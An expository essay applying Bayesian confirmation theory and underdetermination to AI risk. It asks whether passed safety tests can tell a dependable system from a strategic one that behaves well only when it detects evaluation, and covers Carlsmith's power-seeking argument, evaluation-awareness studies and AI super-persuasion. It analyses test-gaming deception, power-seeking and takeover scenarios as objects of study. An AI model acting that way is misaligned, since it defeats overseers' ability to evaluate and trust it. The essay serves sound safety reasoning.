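# Persuasive arguments that cannot be checked, and rival stories that fit the same evidence: the case of AI threats

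## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous often rely on claims that nobody can check yet. Some of these claims are about machines that do not exist, and others are about what an existing machine would do in circumstances that no experimenter can easily arrange. Such warnings may leave readers far more worried, and the replies may leave readers reassured, though neither group has observed anything new. Debates about AI also face a related problem that philosophers of science have studied for more than a century, which is that two accounts can fit all the evidence and still predict different outcomes.

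Suppose an AI system has passed every test its developers could think of. They asked it to help with crimes, left passwords within its reach and gave it chances to cheat, and it behaved well each time. Two stories fit this record, where a story is a connected explanation of the evidence that also implies something about what will happen next. In the dependable story, the system behaves well everywhere, while in the strategic story it behaves well only where it judges that somebody is testing it. The stories differ on what the system will do when a real customer gives it real work.

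The example is only slightly simpler than real cases. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) mentions a model that showed almost no misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what its developers intended) in its evaluations, but internal analyses revealed that it often recognised that it was being evaluated.

The strategic story matters so much because of a more general argument that capable AI could threaten humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out this argument in six premises about the period up to 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that plan with a fair understanding of what power is useful for. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will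 be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, together doing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough subjective probability, conditional on the premises before it, and estimated the probability of all six at about 5 per cent. A year later he had raised this to more than 10 per cent.

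Anyone can track part of this argument by watching what AI systems can do and how much money goes into building them. The last premise is largely a value judgement. Nobody can now test the premises in between, because they concern how systems more capable than any existing one would behave and whether humans could stop them. These premises rest mainly on reasoning about goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes instrumental goals as stepping stones to an agent's final goal, and lists self-preservation and acquiring resources among them. If power helps with nearly any final goal, a system has a reason to seek it almost regardless of which goal it has.

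Experiments on existing systems bear on this only indirectly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes one in which an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, accepts that goals can go wrong in this way but replies that no existing example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. A defender can answer that nobody should expect to see that degree until systems are capable enough, and the experiment cannot show who is right. An argument is unverifiable if, as here, no observation now available can test its conclusion or an essential premise. An unverifiable argument may still be sound.

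Carlsmith's third premise introduces the two stories about a single system. It concerns systems that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy, which more or less means that they have passed their tests.

### What a passed test is worth

Probability theory gives an exact account of how far a run of passes should move anyone. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, so odds of 19 to 1 for the dependable story mean that it is nineteen times as probable as the strategic one. Bayes' rule, in a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives for two rival hypotheses, is:

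posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the dependable story is true, divided by its probability if the strategic story is true.

The system is certain to pass if the dependable story is true. It is also certain to pass if the strategic story is true, provided that it recognises every test. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 1, or 1, so each pass multiplies the odds by 1. After a thousand passes, odds that began at 19 to 1 are still 19 to 1, and an observer who began at even odds is still at even odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence affects the comparison only through likelihood ratios.

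The figure of 19 is invented, and the argument does not depend on it. Real prior odds rest on considerations such as how often similar systems have turned out badly or whether a hypothesis comes with a believable mechanism, and few people could state theirs precisely. This imprecision usually does little harm. Suppose someone can only place the prior odds in favour of the dependable story between 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, which is between 80 and 99 per cent if one of the two stories must be true. Evidence a hundred times more probable on the dependable story would raise both ends of the range above 99.7 per cent. But a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the range as wide as it was, so two people who disagreed before the tests disagree by just as much after them.

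The deadlock depends on the system recognising every test. Let *r* be the chance that it recognises a given test, and suppose that, if the strategic story is true, it misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise one. It then passes each test with probability *r*, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/*r*, and *n* independent passes multiply the prior odds by (1/*r*) to the power *n*. Prior odds of 19 to 1 give the following posterior odds.

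| Chance of recognising a test | Odds after 20 passes | Odds after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 99% | 23 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| 90% | 156 to 1 | about 715,000 to 1 |

In this calculation, a small gap in the system's ability to spot tests makes a large difference to the result. But the bottom row overstates the evidence, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the outcomes are independent given each story. A hundred tests by the same team in the same style may share the features that reveal them as tests. If so, a system that spots one will spot them all, and a hundred passes are little more evidence than one. A strategic system might also misbehave only on the rare occasions when it is likely to succeed, which would move the ratio for each pass back towards 1.

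Odds of 19 to 1 also amount to a probability of 95 per cent only if one of the two stories is true, and perhaps neither is. The system might have no strategy and still go wrong during very long tasks because of some ordinary fault that no test covered. The hypothesis that none of the stories so far thought of is true is called the catch-all. It is hard to include in this kind of calculation, because nobody can say how probable a pass would be under an explanation that nobody has formulated.

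### When the evidence does not settle the matter

Underdetermination means that the available evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If all we know is that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we can tell that they did not buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, the passed tests count heavily against the hypothesis that the system misbehaves openly and often, but they do not settle which of the remaining hypotheses is true.

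Observational equivalence keeps the evidence from favouring either the dependable or the strategic story. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent over a stated range of observations if they give the same probability to every observation in that range. The range matters: *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which defines the relation formally for behavioural tests, notes that equivalence within a set of evaluations does not imply equivalence outside it. The two stories are equivalent over tests that the system recognises, but not over ordinary use, where the strategic story implies bad behaviour sooner or later.

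This makes the underdetermination transient, meaning that new evidence could end it. According to *Underdetermination in Science*, researchers could not use the data to decide between rival accounts of cholera, including contagion and the inhalation of decomposing matter, until they discovered the bacterium. Underdetermination is permanent when no evidence could ever end it. For example, Newton's laws give exactly the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no observation made inside it could show which is true. The philosopher Kyle Stanford finds an intermediate kind throughout the history of science, in which new evidence eventually settles the choice between rival theories, but then another rival appears that fits the evidence equally well. Something similar could happen with AI if testers settled a question about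 one model and then faced it again with the next.

We can easily slide from the transient kind into the permanent kind without noticing. The philosopher André Kukla devised a way to produce a rival to any theory, which is to suppose that the theory holds whenever somebody is observing and that the universe follows different laws the rest of the time. The strategic story looks uncomfortably like one of these rivals. Critics have objected that Kukla's rivals give no reason why observation should make any difference, and Stanford complains that they merely repeat Descartes' evil demon, a deceiver who could be behind any experience. Such a doubt applies equally to every theory, so it gives no special reason to doubt a particular one.

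The strategic story, as stated above, avoids both objections. It has a mechanism, since a system might well learn to tell tests from real work, and it concerns only the observations that the system detects. But suppose the developers run a covert test, the system passes, and a defender of the story replies that the system must have detected that test too. If the defender gives the same reply to every later result, the story becomes one of Kukla's, and no observation can count against it.

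Two theories can fit the same evidence without being equally supported by it. A creationist who holds that God made a young Earth with old-looking fossils can match the geologists observation for observation, yet hardly anyone thinks the fossils support both accounts equally. Philosophers who resist sweeping claims about underdetermination rely on this difference. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the thesis that all evidence underdetermines every theory is little more than speculation based on a poor account of inductive reasoning. The problem about AI requires only one pair of stories that tests have so far failed to separate, and real doubt about whether anything else separates them, so it can arise even if the general thesis is false.

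### What a test takes for granted

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher writing at the start of the twentieth century, pointed out that a hypothesis has no observable consequences by itself. To derive a prediction, a scientist must add auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work and what else is nearby. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

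Astronomers met this problem twice. When the orbit of Uranus differed from what Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Nobody could have known from the orbits alone that a new planet would explain the first discrepancy but not the second.

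A passed safety test favours the dependable story only if we assume that the system could not tell it was being tested. Under that assumption, the strategic story makes a pass less probable, so the likelihood ratio is above 1; otherwise the ratio may be exactly 1. Part of the dispute is therefore about this assumption, which experiments can check. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, and asked them which came from evaluations and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session 89 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best.

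These scores measure how well a model can sort transcripts when asked, so they can't be used as values of *r* in the table above. They don't show whether a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it would act on the answer. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one group that trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models remarked that they were in one. Even so, the assumption is doubtful enough to have practical effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being under evaluation so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

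Duhem's point can also be used to defend the dependable story. Suppose the system fails a test by deleting files it had orders to keep in a simulated office. Someone who trusts the system can reply that it recognised the simulation and knew that nothing real was at stake, a possibility that Li and colleagues also raise. Whether this is a fair defence or an excuse again depends on an assumption about whether the system could tell that the office was simulated.

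Suppose a careful reader holds the odds at 19 to 1, reads Carlsmith's argument, and moves to 4 to 1. No test has failed in the meantime, and the likelihood ratio of everything observed is still 1. Whether the reader has learned something or has only been swayed by good writing depends on whether an argument can justify changing the odds when the data do not. If it can, a further question is what else can favour a story that fits the evidence no better than its rival. The usual candidates are simplicity and the other so-called theoretical virtues. Developers and governments must act while the odds are in dispute, so they also have to decide what to investigate. Some investigations could distinguish the two stories, but another thousand recognisable tests could not.

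## When an argument without new data should change a belief

Assuming that one of the two stories is true, a reader who gives odds of 19 to 1 against the strategic story before reading Carlsmith's argument, and 4 to 1 afterwards, has raised its probability from 5 to 20 per cent. Standard Bayesian theory cannot account for this change, because it describes a reasoner who cannot learn anything from an argument.

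The theory requires a person's probabilities to be coherent, which means that they would never accept a set of bets that was guaranteed to lose them money. Suppose some premises logically imply a conclusion, but a reader gives this implication a probability of only 90 per cent. At long enough odds the reader would bet against it, and that bet loses whatever happens. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every logical truth, including those that no one has proved yet. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner has already taken into account everything that follows from their beliefs, so an argument from those beliefs cannot change their mind.

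Real people don't see everything that follows from what they know. A chess player can see every piece on the board and still learn from a friend that White can force a win in four moves. The philosopher Daniel Garber thought it absurd to treat such ignorance as irrational. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), he wrote that failing to know the smallest prime number above a million should be no worse than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

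### Old evidence and new theories

Garber was answering a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein showed, in 1915, that his new theory of gravity implied it. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But write H for the theory, E for the discrepancy, and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. Everyone was already certain of E, so P(E) was 1, and P(E|H) was 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives:

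P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

The old evidence does not change the theory's probability. Glymour concluded that the Bayesian account fails to describe how scientists reason.

Garber replied that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that H entails E. To make room for this, he gave up the idea of a reasoner who can express and settle every question in science, and compared his own version to a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time. The calculator treats "H entails E" as a single sentence whose probability can be less than 1. Garber's main constraint is that anyone certain of both H and "H entails E" must also be certain of E. His numerical example starts from these probabilities, with E certain throughout:

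| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| H entails E | 30% | 10% |
| H does not entail E | 10% | 50% |

The probability of H begins at 40 per cent. Someone who discovers the entailment can strike out the bottom row without observing anything new. That leaves 40 points, 30 of which belong to H, so its probability rises to 75 per cent.

Garber allowed one exception. If a scientist builds a hypothesis specifically to account for some evidence, they know from the start that it fits, so the fit gives them no further reason to believe it. So anyone who invents the strategic story to explain how a dangerous system could pass every test can't then count the passes as evidence for it.

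A reader who had never considered the story can still learn from it. Suppose this reader began at even odds and moved to 19 to 1 for the dependable story because they assumed that a dangerous system would have failed some of the tests. Once the argument shows them that a dangerous system able to recognise tests would have passed, they should move much of the way back toward even odds, because they had misjudged evidence they already had. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this kind of work as a precondition for using Bayes' rule, because one has to understand each hypothesis well enough to work out what the world would look like if it were true.

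### Objections to Garber

Garber proved that suitable probabilities exist, but not that anyone ought to have them. If the table's top row were 10 and 30 and its bottom row 30 and 30, H would still begin at 40 per cent and his constraint would still hold, but discovering the entailment would lower H to 25 per cent. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, review several attempts to add conditions that would rule out such cases, and find fault with each. Richard Jeffrey's version requires that a hypothesis should not become less probable when we learn that it makes a definite prediction about the evidence, whichever way the prediction goes. Jan Sprenger objected that precise predictions are a reason to work on a theory, not to believe it.

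In a later version, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replace "entails" with "adequately explains" and also consider whether the best competing hypothesis explains the evidence. This suits AI better, since nobody can strictly deduce a system's behaviour from either story. But Eva and Hartmann point out that the conditions allow the odd result that a hypothesis becomes less probable when we learn that it explains the evidence and its competitor does not. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* calls this version and a related one by Sprenger either unsound or under-motivated.

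Eva and Hartmann propose instead that old evidence supports a hypothesis when we become more confident that only that hypothesis explains it. On this view, the passed tests add little support to an argument for the strategic story, because the dependable story explains them too. The argument may still weaken the dependable story, which is no longer the only explanation.

A more basic objection is that Garber is wrong about what confirmed Einstein's theory. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, observes that physicists have always said that Mercury's orbit confirmed it, whereas Garber has to say that the discovery that the theory entails the orbit did. Howson accepts that this discovery made Einstein more confident. But a drug might also have done so, and nobody would say that the drug confirmed the theory. For Howson, the orbit confirms the theory because it was much more probable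 if Einstein was right than if the only rival theory was, and the derivation merely let people see this.

His answer requires a probability for the orbit that ignores the fact that everyone already knew about it. Howson once defined this as the probability a person would have given the evidence had they not known it. Critics replied that this number may not exist, because in some cases the person would never have thought of the hypothesis without the evidence, or would be dead, because knowing the evidence once saved their life. In 2017 he turned to an objective kind of probability, which measures how plausible one statement makes another, regardless of what anyone believes. That avoids the question of what someone would have believed without the evidence, but leaves the old problem of where objective prior probabilities come from.

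The comparison with a drug is useful even for those who reject the rest of Howson's theory, because it shows that a frightening essay can cause a belief without justifying it. If Howson is right, an argument justifies changing a belief when it reveals a likelihood ratio that the evidence had all along. For the passed tests that ratio is 1, so an argument about them can at most undo an earlier overestimate. Carlsmith also relies on facts outside the tests, such as the commercial incentives to build capable systems, and an argument could show that these matter more than a reader had realised.

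An argument can also introduce a hypothesis that the reader had never thought of. Wenmackers and Romeijn, in *New theory about old evidence*, include from the start a catch-all hypothesis, which covers every theory not yet proposed, and represent it by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When a new theory is proposed, the old catch-all is split into that theory and a smaller catch-all. Suppose a reader gives 90 per cent to the dependable story and 10 per cent to the possibility that something else is going on. On hearing the strategic story, they might move 4 of those 10 points to it. They now have a specific new fear, but their estimate that the system is dependable need not fall. To lower that estimate, they need a further reason, such as having decided that 10 per cent was too small for everything they had not thought of.

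### Persuasiveness as a piece of evidence

All of this assumes that we can follow the argument and judge its steps. Often we can't, because the subject is too technical or a premise can't be checked. We can still treat the fact that we came across a persuasive argument as evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely we were to come across such a persuasive argument if the claim is true than if it is false.

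Take a claim with a prior probability of 1 per cent. Suppose the chance of meeting an argument this persuasive is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Then:

P(claim | argument) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.029

The probability rises to about 2.9 per cent. Out of a thousand such claims, ten would be true. We would meet persuasive arguments for nine of those ten and for 297 of the 990 false ones, so nearly all the persuasive arguments we met would be for false claims. Meeting one still triples the odds that a claim is true. If the chance of meeting a persuasive argument were 0.9 whether the claim was true or false, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 1 per cent, however convinced we felt.

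The figure of 0.3 depends on the listener as much as on the argument. An expert who finds persuasive arguments for 90 per cent of true claims but only 3 per cent of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 30, which would raise the same prior of 1 per cent to about 23 per cent. Two people who find the same essay equally convincing can therefore be right to change their minds by very different amounts.

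How much an argument should change a belief also depends on how the argument reached us. The calculation so far assumes that only one argument was tried. A motivated speaker, such as a campaigner or a company's public relations staff, can try several arguments and present the one that works best. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the probabilities used above, 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the audience never hears about the failures. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.9)ⁿ if the claim is true and 1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ if it is false.

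| Arguments the speaker can try | Chance of a persuasive one if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 1.03% |

With ten attempts, the argument provides almost no evidence for the claim, even if it is word for word the one that tripled the odds in the first row. In practice the attempts would rarely be independent, so its strength as evidence would decline more slowly. People tend to overlook that selection also makes a failure to persuade informative. If a speaker with plenty of time and money still can't produce a persuasive case, that is strong evidence against the claim, because such a failure would be very surprising if the claim were true.

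Both sides of any dispute about danger have motives of this kind. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on low-probability catastrophes, warns that an advocate of a technology wants to find it safe and a protester wants to find it dangerous, and that either wish can bias the analysis. A company that sells AI systems and a group that campaigns against them can both choose which arguments to publish.

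Repetition can also move a belief too far. Ten essays that all rely on the claim that power is useful for nearly any goal are close to one piece of evidence, so a reader who changes their belief a little after each one will change it far too much overall. *Bayesian updating in real life* describes the same mistake, in which someone remembers many small impressions that all pointed one way and doesn't notice that they were "basically the same gut check repeatedly".

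### Declining to be persuaded

One response is to stop letting certain arguments change our beliefs. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a lightly edited repost of an earlier essay. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other eccentric historians, whose theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

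Alexander himself makes the Bayesian argument that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, so one should keep one's prior. This is the calculation in which true and false arguments each have a 0.9 probability of convincing. But he also says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, which the calculation does not justify. With a likelihood ratio of 1, a prior of 1 per cent stays at 1 per cent rather than falling to zero.

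Alexander reserves the policy for fields he knows little about and where arguments are notoriously deceptive, and he trusts his own reasoning in most others. He thinks most people should use it far more widely, because politicians, swindlers and terrorist recruiters can exploit anyone who accepts every argument they can't refute. Even very clever people sometimes seem to follow the policy. Alexander mentions the simulation argument, which concludes that we may well be living in a computer simulation. He has never heard a coherent refutation of it, nor met anyone who lives as though it were true.

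The policy also blocks conclusions that are surprising and true. In the example of a thousand claims, someone who ignores every persuasive argument avoids 297 errors and misses nine truths. That is a good result if the errors and the truths matter equally, but it may be a terrible one if one of the nine is a warning of a catastrophe. Alexander acknowledges that people who never learn this helplessness, though more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, are also the only ones who can find out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The policy also protects whatever a person already believes, and he remarks that in some circles the strange-sounding claim is that astrology doesn't work.

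We cannot clearly apply the policy to AI risk until we decide which field the question belongs to. Alexander could defer to the settled opinion of professional ancient historians. Someone who wants to do the same for AI risk must first find experts whose views about machines that do not exist yet have been shown to be reliable. An argument that fails to persuade us may still give us reason to investigate. A claim whose probability has risen from 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent is still very probably false, but it may be worth paying someone to check.

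### Arguments written by machines

The likelihood ratio for a persuasive argument depends on how hard it is to produce one for a false claim. If AI systems make this easy, the ratio will fall for everybody. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes, and argues that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. The main result would be what philosophers call undercutting defeat, in which a belief loses its support without being shown to be false. If I believe a wall is red because it looks red, and then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, I lose my reason for the belief but have no reason to think the wall is some other colour.

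The paper argues that the spread of highly persuasive AI-generated arguments would do this to beliefs formed through argument in general. That would include beliefs that rest on good arguments by honest people, since a listener often can't tell these from the rest. The paper also predicts that such systems would encourage motivated reasoning. Anyone could ask one for an excellent case for what they already wanted to think.

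The defeat would be most serious for arguments whose most important premises cannot be checked, whether they are meant to alarm people about AI or to reassure them. Other arguments depend less on sounding persuasive. A mathematician can check each line of a proof, and a claim about next week's weather can soon be compared with what happens.

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) worries less about AI's persuasive ability than about a few powerful actors coming to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. He judged from the research then available that AI was roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and thought some of the fears overblown. Newer experiments could overturn that judgment, but his main worry does not depend on it. Actors who dominated the marketplace would be selecting arguments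 on a much larger scale than a single speaker choosing among ten drafts. A listener who consulted several other speakers to correct for one speaker's motives might find that they had all taken their arguments from the same source.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A reader who has studied an argument and found no flaw should still allow for one that they missed. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this. Let X be the claim that a catastrophe will happen, and A the claim that the argument is sound:

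P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An argument supplies only the first quantity on the right, the probability of X if the argument is sound, and the reader has to supply the others. Suppose an argument, if sound, would make a catastrophe 50 per cent probable. The reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is sound, and would put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 per cent if it is not. The reader's probability of a catastrophe should then be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.157, or 15.7 per cent. This is far below 50 per cent, but far above the 1 per cent that the reader would believe if they dismissed the argument altogether.

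Ord and colleagues designed the formula for reassuring arguments, where its effect can be much larger. They imagine a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. One in a thousand is hardly an excessive allowance for error. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that the top journals attract, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

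The same correction applies to reassurance about AI. Suppose someone argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.1 per cent. A reader gives the argument a generous 90 per cent chance of being sound, and would put the danger at 10 per cent if it is not. The reader's overall estimate should then be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1 per cent, which is about eleven times the argument's figure. Ord and colleagues note that the effect is reversed for extremely high estimates. If an argument concludes that catastrophe is almost certain, a reader should be less sure than that, because almost any allowance for error lowers the figure.

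In the alarming AI example, nearly all of the 15.7 per cent comes from the first term, so people who disagree about whether the argument is sound are likely to disagree widely about the danger. In the reassuring example, nearly all of the 1.1 per cent comes from the second term, so the result depends mostly on how dangerous AI would be if the reassuring argument were unsound. That quantity is the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues, who apply the formula to a particle collider, concede that we have very little idea what value to give the corresponding quantity there.

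A flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion false. The safety case for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

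Further arguments can reduce the room for error if they are independent, so that a flaw in one would not be a flaw in the others. Ord and colleagues recommend seeking such arguments, and having one team assess a risk and another look for flaws in the assessment. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the remaining 10 per cent would raise the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

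The formula also lets us check the reader whose odds against the strategic story moved from 19 to 1 down to 4 to 1. Suppose they think Carlsmith's argument would make that story 50 per cent probable for this system if it is sound, and would leave the probability at 5 per cent if it is not. Moving to 20 per cent is then correct only if they give the argument a one in three chance of being sound. A reader who gives it a one in ten chance should move only to 9.5 per cent, or odds of about 9.5 to 1 against.

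## What can favour one story when both fit the data

The calculations about the tested system began from odds of 19 to 1 for the dependable story, but nothing so far justifies those odds. If both stories made every pass certain, the test results can't justify them. People usually appeal instead to features of the stories, such as being simpler, agreeing better with what we already know, having predicted the results before they came in, or having no serious competitor. Philosophers disagree about whether such features are signs of truth or only make a story more convenient to use, and the answer differs from one feature to the next. But first it is worth checking whether the data really support both stories equally.

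### Fit and support

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher W. V. Quine claimed that anyone could hold on to any theory, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replied that Quine had failed to distinguish four relations between a theory and the evidence. A theory may be logically compatible with the evidence, entail it, explain it, or be supported by it. Anyone can make a theory compatible with a conflicting result by dropping an assumption that connected the two, but they then lose any other explanations that relied on that assumption.

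Even a story that entails the evidence may not be supported by it. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, repeats an example from Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. If coffee cures colds, people with colds who drink it for several days will recover. They do recover, but nobody counts this as evidence that coffee cures colds, because colds clear up anyway.

If an AI system passes a covert test, someone can still defend the strategic story by insisting that the system must have spotted the test. But they then have to believe that it can recognise even tests that closely copy real work, and the pass itself is no evidence that it can.

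Two stories can also fit the same record to different degrees. Suppose a dependable system passes each test with a probability of 98 per cent, because it sometimes makes an honest mistake, while a strategic system passes with certainty. Twenty passes in a row then have a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, on the dependable story, and 100 per cent on the strategic one. If the strategic story began at 5 per cent, its probability afterwards is:

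0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.67) ≈ 0.073

After a spotless record, the probability that the system is strategic rises slightly, to about 7.3 per cent, because a system trying to look good is less likely to slip. Whether the probability rises or falls depends on how well a strategic system actually performs.

| Chance that a strategic system passes each test | Strategic story after 20 passes | After 100 passes |
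|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3% | 28% |
| 98% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

These figures again assume that the tests are independent. Over a long record, differences of two or three percentage points, too small to notice in a single test, decide which story the data favour. So when someone says that both stories fit the data, we should ask how probable the data were under each story. Often the stories look tied only because no one has worked this out.

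The strategic story in the top row gains support at the risk of being refuted by a single failure, because it gives failure no probability. A more cautious version might allow for any result, but its probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so it can't make every result likely. Suppose a test can end in four ways: the system does the task, refuses, makes a mistake or sabotages the work. One story gives the first outcome a probability of 90 per cent, and another gives each outcome 25 per cent. If the system does the task, the first story gains on the second by a factor of 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. After three tests with that result, it has gained by a factor of about 47. The second story loses ground even though no result contradicts it, because it spreads its probability evenly over all four outcomes.

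### Simplicity

Philosophers call simplicity, scope, coherence and similar features theoretical virtues. Thomas Kuhn listed five, but he did not think they led science towards truth. Samuel Schindler disagrees and argues that a theory with all five is likely to be true. Bas van Fraassen holds that the virtues give us reasons to use a theory or think about it, but not to believe it.

Tulodziecki argues that even if the virtues were signs of truth, they would not decide many cases, because serious rivals nearly always have some of them, in different mixtures and to different degrees. One theory may explain more while the other makes better predictions, and nobody has a principled way to weigh one virtue against the other. Bad theories have virtues too. She points out that "everything is caused by fairies" is fairly simple and unifies a great deal.

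Probability theory favours simplicity in one narrow sense. A claim can't become more probable when we add another claim to it, so "the system passes tests" is at least as probable as "the system passes tests and wants power". This doesn't help us choose between our two stories, because in both, the system behaves well in tests, and each adds a claim about how it behaves elsewhere.

Which story is simpler depends on whether we count behaviours or goals, and neither way of counting is obviously right. The dependable story describes one pattern of behaviour, while the strategic story describes two and a way of switching between them. Defenders of the strategic story can reply that a single goal explains both patterns. The dependable story is more convenient, because it lets developers predict how a system will behave in use from how it behaved in the laboratory, but that convenience is not evidence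 that the prediction will be correct.

### Coherence with what we already know

Coherence more plausibly bears on truth, because what we already know includes evidence that the test record leaves out. Laudan and Leplin describe how such evidence can support a theory indirectly. If a broad theory implies two separate hypotheses, evidence for the second supports the broad theory, and so gives some support to the first. Their example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. They say that atomic theory did not imply this motion, but that the motion supported atomic theory by supporting statistical mechanics, the larger programme to which atomic theory belonged. Tulodziecki finds the argument plausible but notes Samir Okasha's objection that it combines contradictory principles of confirmation.

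Even if an AI system's own tests favour neither story, an experiment on a different system could favour one. If researchers found that a common training method often produced strategic behaviour, the strategic story would become more probable for other systems trained the same way, including any that had passed every test. It would become less probable if researchers looked hard for such behaviour and rarely found it. How much the probability should change depends on how similar the systems are, which is disputed.

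Coherence can favour both sides. In the argument about whether continents move, each camp could point to a branch of earth science that supported its view, and they disagreed about which branch mattered more. Someone who worries about AI can say that the strategic story fits what we know about goals and power, while someone who doesn't can say that the dependable story fits the experience of people who use these systems every day. Both claims are right, so the two sides have to argue about how much we can learn about the system in question from each body of knowledge.

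### Predicting the result or fitting it afterwards

Laudan explains that Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for requiring scientific theories to be falsifiable, thought a result was a good test of a theory that predicted it, but no test of a theory that someone came up with after learning the result.

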